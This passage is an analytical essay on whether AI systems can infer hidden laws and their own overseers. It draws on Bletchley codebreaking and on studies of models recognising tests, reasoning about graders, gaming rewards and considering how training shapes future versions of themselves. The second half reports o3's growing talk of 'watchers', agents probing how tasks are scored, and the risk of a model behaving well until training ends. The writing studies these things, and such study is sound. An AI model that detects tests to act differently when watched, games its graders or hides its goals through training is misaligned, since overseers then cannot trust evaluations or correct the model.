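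When the repaired network was given only two past positions, its internal activity encoded the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When it was given 100, its activity encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse about as well, but the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). The network that used ellipses made better predictions because fitting a curve through many points averages out the noise. Training that rewarded only accurate prediction would therefore have favoured the ellipse version over the one with the more general law.

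The reply does not fully answer the original criticism. Liu and colleagues showed that the force could be read from the network's activity, but Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network would use the force in a new task, and a network can contain information it doesn't use. Reading out the force also required someone who already knew what to look for. Some newer tests don't rely on prediction. For example, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares the form of a proposed equation with that of the hidden one.

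### Recognising Paris from a list of distances

Language models can also draw inferences from scattered facts without doing experiments. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five real cities labels such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known place. The known places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included some random error. None of the statements identified the five cities. When asked about City 50337, the model could often correctly identify it as Paris, place it in France and name a food eaten there, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the statements again.

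The inference is simple in principle, since three accurate distances usually fix a point on the globe and an atlas shows which city is there. Remarkably, training on separate statements was enough for the model to combine them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt and allowed no written reasoning.

The model matched a new label to a city already in its training data, which is a lesser achievement than inferring an unknown planet, as Le Verrier did. A stricter test would use distances to an imaginary town in the middle of an ocean and check whether the model reported an unknown place or named the nearest real one.

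Another experiment in the same study is closer to finding hidden structure. The model saw pairs of numbers produced by two rules, such as subtracting 1 and multiplying by 3, without any name for the rules or any hint that there were two. When asked afterwards to list the functions it could compute, it named the right ones more often than chance. However, the rules were ordinary arithmetic, and the researchers called the ability unreliable, particularly for complicated structures. A naive system would not have prior knowledge of geography or arithmetic to draw on.

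### Could a model from 1911 find general relativity?

All these tests use laws that somebody had already thought of. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test, described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

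The cutoff year matters a great deal. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent and used it to calculate that gravity bends light. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry, and the mathematics of curved spaces was in print. A model with a 1911 cutoff would have to connect ideas already in its training data, while one with a 1906 cutoff would also have to come up with the equivalence.

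Several people have trained models only on old text, but none of these models allows a fair version of the test. Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on English text published before 1931, which could have included accounts of general relativity. Michael Hla trained a smaller model on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of some of the experiments that later puzzled physicists. Its answers sometimes included the claim that light comes in definite amounts of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, but Hla found the model too small to reason properly.

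Such fragments are hard to interpret. An old book may carry a modern introduction or the wrong date, and a single page could reveal the answer. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas if the examples come from a newer model. The choice of questions can leak information too, because someone who knows the answer knows which experiments to mention. A failure would be just as hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than a modern model is trained on, and a model that is weak at mathematics would fail even if the necessary ideas could be inferred from the text.

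Tom Zahavy, also of Google DeepMind, argues that general relativity did not start from a prediction error. The history largely supports this, since Einstein used the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit to check his theories, not to find them. He began with a contradiction between two successful theories. Special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors would have had little reason to work on that contradiction.

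AI results in mathematics in 2026 show that a system can make major discoveries without prediction error to guide it. In July, the model Fable produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Pure mathematics has no observations to be wrong about, so these results count heavily against Zahavy's point if it means that AI systems cannot get far without prediction error.

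AI systems' results on mathematical problems are weaker evidence about whether they can find a new theory of the physical world. Mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, and a checked proof or counterexample settles them. Einstein had to decide which conflict was worth pursuing and which assumption to give up, then wait for astronomers to measure the bending of starlight. Current systems struggle with even a much easier version of that choice. When nobody told GPT-6-Astra what to investigate in a room of balls and boxes, it missed five out of every six altered laws.

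## Whether a confined system could model its overseers

The altered laws in those rooms of balls and boxes had authors. Yang and colleagues decided that two balls should rise whenever they were close together, and a model that found this law could have gone on to ask who had chosen it and why. Whether a confined system could get from a regularity to the people behind it depends on four premises:

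1. The overseers' choices leave regularities in the system's inputs.
2. These regularities contain enough information to distinguish overseers from other possible causes.
3. The system can represent agents, meaning things that act in order to bring something about.
4. The overseers do not remove the regularities or keep varying them.

If all four are true, a system with enough data and computing power could infer that it has overseers and predict some of what they will do. Codebreaking is a better guide here than astronomy, because nobody designed the orbit of Uranus, whereas codebreakers look for something that other people designed and want to keep hidden.

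### A machine reconstructed from its output

From the middle of 1941, British listeners intercepted German army messages between Athens and Vienna in an unfamiliar cipher, which the codebreakers at Bletchley Park named Tunny. The cipher came from a machine made by the Lorenz company, which nobody at Bletchley saw until the very end of the war, according to Codes and Ciphers' *The Lorenz Cipher*. In *FISH and I*, a 1998 lecture, the mathematician Bill Tutte explained how he and his colleagues had worked out the machine's structure without seeing it.

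Teleprinters wrote each letter as five symbols, each a dot or a cross. The machine generated a stream of letters called the key and added it to the message, symbol by symbol. Two equal symbols add up to a dot and two different ones to a cross. If C is the clear message, K the key and Z the cipher text, then

C + K = Z.

Under this rule, adding anything to itself gives only dots. So if an operator uses the same key for two messages, adding the two cipher texts removes the key and leaves C₁ + C₂. A codebreaker can then guess a likely word in one message and see whether sensible text appears at the same place in the other. Once both messages are readable, adding one of them to its cipher text gives the key.

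An operator made this mistake when sending the same message twice, at about 4,000 letters each time. Stanford's *Depth Attack* (2008) notes that the operator used abbreviations and different spacing the second time. The differences helped the codebreakers a great deal, because two identical messages would have cancelled out completely. John Tiltman read both messages and recovered about 4,000 letters of key. Three months later nobody had made sense of the key, and Tutte was given a copy to try.

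Tutte took the first symbol of every letter, wrote these out in rows, and looked for patterns that recurred in the same columns. If part of the machine repeats itself every p letters, rows of length p will line up the repeats. He chose the row length using the twelve letters that began every message, which Bletchley took to be the starting positions of twelve wheels. Eleven of these letters seemed to have 25 possible values and the last only 23. Tutte therefore tried both numbers at once with rows of 23 × 25 = 575 symbols, though he recalled that he didn't have "much faith in this procedure".

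The columns showed little, but many patterns recurred one row down and one place to the left, so they were repeating after 574 letters. According to the Bill Tutte Memorial, Tutte thought a wheel with 574 positions unlikely. He tried 41, a factor of 574, and the repeats became even clearer.

The first symbol turned out to be the sum of two sequences. One came from a wheel with 41 positions that moved one place with every letter. The other came from a wheel with 43 positions that moved only some of the time. While the second wheel stood still, it added the same symbol several times in a row. Adding a run of dots leaves the first wheel's pattern unchanged, and adding a run of crosses swaps its dots and crosses, so pieces of that pattern remained visible.

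The rest of the research section then joined in and found a similar pair of wheels for each of the other four symbols. The regular wheels had 41, 31, 29, 26 and 23 positions, and the irregular ones had 43, 47, 51, 53 and 59. The irregular wheels always moved together, and two more wheels, with 37 and 61 positions, controlled when they moved.

Tutte's colleagues thought he had been lucky that 575 is one more than a multiple of 41. He replied that he would otherwise have gone on to the other four symbols, and that the fifth had a wheel with 23 positions, whose repeats would have lined up exactly in rows of 575.

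The twelve wheels have 501 positions in all, each set to a dot or a cross, so their patterns amount to 501 bits. The key contained about 20,000 symbols, forty times as many. That was more than enough for someone who had the right kind of machine in mind. However, reversing every symbol on both wheels of a pair leaves the key unchanged, so no amount of key could show which version the Germans were using.

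Having enough information did not guarantee success. In early 1942 Bletchley recovered another 1,000 letters of key, still ten times as many symbols as there were unknowns, but Tutte's method failed on it. The Germans had improved the patterns on the irregular wheels, and the telltale runs had become rarer. Alan Turing later found a different way to analyse such keys.

### What the codebreakers already knew

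Tunny was a new cipher machine, but of a kind familiar to the codebreakers at Bletchley. Tiltman knew of the Vernam system, in which a teleprinter adds a key to a message, and everyone there knew that cipher machines had wheels. They could read German, and they knew that military messages often contained stock words such as "Spruchnummer" (message number). Above all, they knew that people were sending the messages, who those people were and why they were writing.

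In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski had worked out the internal wiring of Enigma, another German cipher machine, and he too relied on human habits. Operators chose a three-letter setting for each message and enciphered it twice at the start, so the first and fourth letters of the message stood for the same letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Rejewski could join these links into chains using a day's messages, and the lengths of the chains narrowed down how the machine could be enciphering letters. Operators also helped him by favoring settings such as AAA. He had two months of official settings as well, which a German had sold to French intelligence. He was still stuck until he guessed that the designers had connected the keyboard to the wheels in alphabetical order.

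A naive system would have almost none of this knowledge. If it received the Tunny key without explanation, it could discover the repeat after 41 steps and might eventually find a short program that reproduced the whole stream. But it would have no reason to think of metal wheels, an army or a war, because the key depends only on the machine's sequence of steps.

The wheel sizes contain a hint of purpose. No two share a factor other than 1, which gives the longest possible time before all the wheels return to their starting positions together. Twelve numbers picked at random would have this property less than once in 10,000 tries. A system that understood the advantage might suspect that somebody had chosen the numbers, but it could be wrong. Nobody chose the life cycles of cicadas, yet some emerge every 13 years and others every 17, which are both prime numbers.

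### Traces that nobody meant to leave

The premise that overseers' choices leave regularities is the easiest to accept, since anyone who selects inputs has to select something. The traces can also be hard to remove. *EvalDetectBench* tests whether language models can tell if a transcript comes from a test or from ordinary use. In one experiment, six models each judged the same set of coding sessions, all of which came from ordinary use and had been written by those six models. Which model had written a session accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the verdicts, though it should have made no difference. Researchers then replaced up to the last nine messages of each session with new ones written by the judging model, and the original writer still accounted for between 8.4% and 11.3%.

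Such traces are evidence of an origin, but not necessarily of an overseer. The number-sorting program could favour an agent over a maintenance schedule as the reason for its running slowly at weekends only if it had data that depended on what the agent wanted.

Suppose the program occasionally returns a batch in the wrong order and then receives the same batch again. If 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong and exactly those 100 batches come back, a hypothesis on which repeats occur at random needs about 808 bits to record which batches repeated. The hypothesis that something upstream wants sorted lists needs almost none, and it also predicts the response to kinds of error that have not occurred yet. But a short script that checks the order and resends failures would produce the same repeats, and it takes far fewer bits to describe than a person. The script is an overseer in the sense that it tests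 the program, but the repeats are no evidence that a person wrote it.

### How agents differ from planets

This example shows why agents can be easier to infer than planets. A single purpose or habit can explain many different actions. Someone who knows that an operator is lazy can predict shortcuts in the operator's future messages. A confined system can also provoke a reaction from an agent by changing its own outputs, whereas Urbain Le Verrier could only work from observations of Uranus's motion.

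The reasoner has to be able to think of agents, though. A creature raised in a simulated world with other creatures would already have the concept. A system with goals of its own might form it by supposing that something else works the same way. The sorting program has neither advantage and could at best define its overseer as whatever sends back the batches it gets wrong. That definition would let it predict repeats, but would not suggest that the overseer might have plans for it.

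Agents are harder to infer when they don't want to be inferred. Neptune kept pulling Uranus the same way after Le Verrier published his calculations, but the Germans kept changing the Tunny cipher. They noticed that the twelve letters at the start of each message gave information away, and replaced them with a number that the operator presumably looked up in a book. They also began changing the wheel patterns every day instead of once a month, and made the movement of the irregular wheels depend partly on the message itself.

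Tutte had meanwhile found a regularity that they had overlooked. He added each symbol to the one after it, which gives a dot whenever the two are equal. Since the irregular wheels often stood still together, most of their contribution disappeared in this form. When he combined the first two of the five streams, he calculated that the wheels' contribution would be a dot about 70% of the time, and that of a typical military message about 60%. The two contributions cancel when they are equal, with probability

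0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54.

The first two regular wheels have 41 × 31 = 1,271 possible combinations of starting positions. With the right combination, the cipher text should agree with the wheels about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for a wrong one. In a message of 4,000 letters, 54% is five standard deviations above chance, while the best of 1,271 wrong combinations would usually be little more than three above. Bletchley built its Colossus computers to do this counting and kept reading messages until the war in Europe ended.

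This history suggests that overseers cannot easily hide their traces, because the Germans could remove only the regularities they noticed. But the overseers of a confined system are in a much stronger position than the Germans, who could not observe Tutte's work. They control all the system's inputs, can read its outputs and perhaps its internal activity, and can test what it has worked out. In *That Alien Message*, the beings outside take no such precautions, which makes the humans' task much easier.

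Unlike a planet, overseers can also leave false traces. If the sorting program's overseers delayed the batches every tenth day, the program would infer a ten-day week, and the overseers could make its other inputs fit that pattern. A system that suspected a trick could give less weight to every pattern, but it would then learn less from the genuine ones.

### A circuit that became a radio

A system can exploit something outside itself without having a model of it. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm. A computer tried different connections between transistors, kept the ones whose output scored best, and varied them. Some of the winning circuits used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up radio signals from nearby computers, and amplified those signals instead of oscillating themselves.

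The circuit exploited a leak, but nothing in it represented a computer or a room. Selection had rewarded a rhythmic output, and an aerial was one way to get it. By Stark's theorem about driven systems, a circuit's behaviour can contain a full record of whatever drives it, but the circuit may not be able to use that record for anything else. A system that represented the source could, for instance, predict that the rhythm would stop if someone switched the computers off. Bird and Layzell, not the circuit, inferred the source after noticing unexpected output.

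*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations within the game, which made it appear to have succeeded. The collection consists of surprises, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Most of these cases can also be explained without supposing that the system had a model of the people who set the task, because trial and error finds whatever the scoring rewards, including things the designers forgot to rule out.

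Another account in the collection shows how easily an observer could make the opposite mistake. Over 40 days of playing Go against itself, AlphaGo Zero discovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. It discovered the human openings because they work well in Go whoever is playing, but an observer who saw them in its games might think it had learned about human players.

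Knowing how a source works may also be useless. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park worked out the mechanism of a German air force machine they called Sturgeon, but Tutte recalled that nobody thought of a way to use this knowledge to read the messages.

### Models that recognise a test

Language models are informed systems, and there is far more evidence about them. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether these models can recognise a test. According to *EvalDetectBench*, they showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each was a test or real use. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI system used tools to carry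 out tasks.

*EvalDetectBench* repeated the exercise with newer material, 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. A question that worked well for one model could work badly for another, so the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. The paper lists the chosen questions for six models, and for four of them, one question was whether the exchange seemed to have arisen naturally or to follow a plan. Scores for 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

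A model with a score of 0.89 could correctly flag about 80% of tests while wrongly flagging about 20% of real conversations. If one conversation in a thousand is a test, the model will raise about 250 false alarms for every test it flags. At that rate, its flags would nearly always be wrong in ordinary use but usually right within a set of tests, which is why the researchers worry about what the tests measure.

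There is a more basic objection, that a model may only be recognising what tests look like. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Earlier researchers had trained probes to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive layout. Devbunova had a model rewrite real users' requests in that layout, for example as multiple-choice questions. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

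| | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | Real requests | Real requests in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained in the usual way | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| Probe trained on all four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was detecting the layout. Devbunova takes the second row as a sign that the network also represents the context, which a probe can find if its training separates context from layout. But the probe may instead have learned to recognise the dataset, because the conversational test items were opening lines of dialogues from a single dataset, and an opening line contains little to mark it as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise treats sensitivity to such features of benchmarks as a central concern. The experiment also used only one fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B.

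Larger models seem to rely less on format when judging whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* examined the reasons that six small models gave for their judgments. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned the format or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, the share fell to about 60%, and about 35% concerned the purpose of the prompt or a remembered benchmark. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but a second method gave a consistent result. In the smaller of two related models, 5% of the words and symbols in a prompt accounted for about 70% of the signal that it was a test, compared with about 45% in the larger one.

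The same researchers tried to remove the signs that a prompt was a test. They took 200 prompts that the models confidently classified as tests and had another model rewrite them to sound like ordinary use. The rewrites changed the verdict 48% of the time on average. Adjusting the network's internal activity as well raised the figure to about 70%. Overseers can therefore remove many of the signs but, at least by these methods, not all.

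Models seem to detect when they are being tested, but their answers rarely show it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that probes could distinguish tests from real use in each of six open models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's output hardly predicted which answers would contain one. The distinction was already present, though weaker, before the models were trained for conversation. They presumably learned it from human text, in which test questions and ordinary requests look different.

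None of these results shows a model inferring an outer world. A model can recognise a test without deducing that testers exist, and language models have already read about testers. In a 2024 anecdote that comes closer, Claude 3 Opus had to find a particular statement in a long text, and it remarked that somebody might have put the statement there "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". The model noticed that the statement did not fit its surroundings and inferred a person's possible reason for putting it there. This was a selective abduction, because the model already had the concept of a test, but it started from an anomaly.

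A stricter experiment would give a model tasks from an evaluator with an invented habit that no text describes, such as always following a question about rivers with one about clocks. The model would have to predict and explain the evaluator's next choice. The experimenters could then alter the habit to see whether the model detected the change.

### Reasoning about graders and training

Some models now reason about how somebody will judge their work even when the task doesn't mention being judged. Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog in March 2026. They followed the company's model o3 through a stage of training that rewarded it for solving problems and included no behavioural tests. The share of runs in which o3 said that someone was testing its alignment rose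 from 2% to 20.6% on behavioural tests, while the share on tests of ability stayed at zero.

Reasoning about graders and monitors in general increased on both kinds of test, even where the model's reasoning had not become longer. In one task, the model talked more about being evaluated as training went on when the instructions stated that a high score would prevent its release, but not when they stated that a low score would.

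The model's picture of its overseers was often vague or wrong. It wrote of "watchers", a "scoreboard" and an "aggregator", and the researchers had to read many transcripts to work out what it meant. It mentioned Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, more often than it mentioned OpenAI, and it seemed to use "Redwood" for almost anything connected with safety or testing. These terms work somewhat like role definitions, in that the model reasoned about whoever does the scoring and gave that role a name it had read.

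Reviewers confirmed similar reasoning in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT production traffic. The reasoning in those turns reflected a general idea of oversight but did not identify the model's actual situation, including where it was running.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 security incident and concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how their tasks were scored.

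In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered how its present actions would affect later versions of itself (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). It reasoned, for example, that a bad action might be reinforced and so become more likely in future. The researchers noticed this while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to produce the behaviour.

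GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman point out that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them, by behaving well until training ended. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of the model's thinking about graders and rewards during training.

The transcripts are good evidence that a language model can represent its overseers and their purposes, but much weaker evidence that it can infer them from its inputs. GLM-5.3 was presumably trained on many descriptions of how developers train models, and "my outputs may be used to train me" is a reasonable assumption for any system that can identify itself as a language model. It could reach that conclusion without finding any leaks. To test inference, researchers would need to ask the model about a fact of its own training that no published text contains, and have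 someone who knows the answer check its response.
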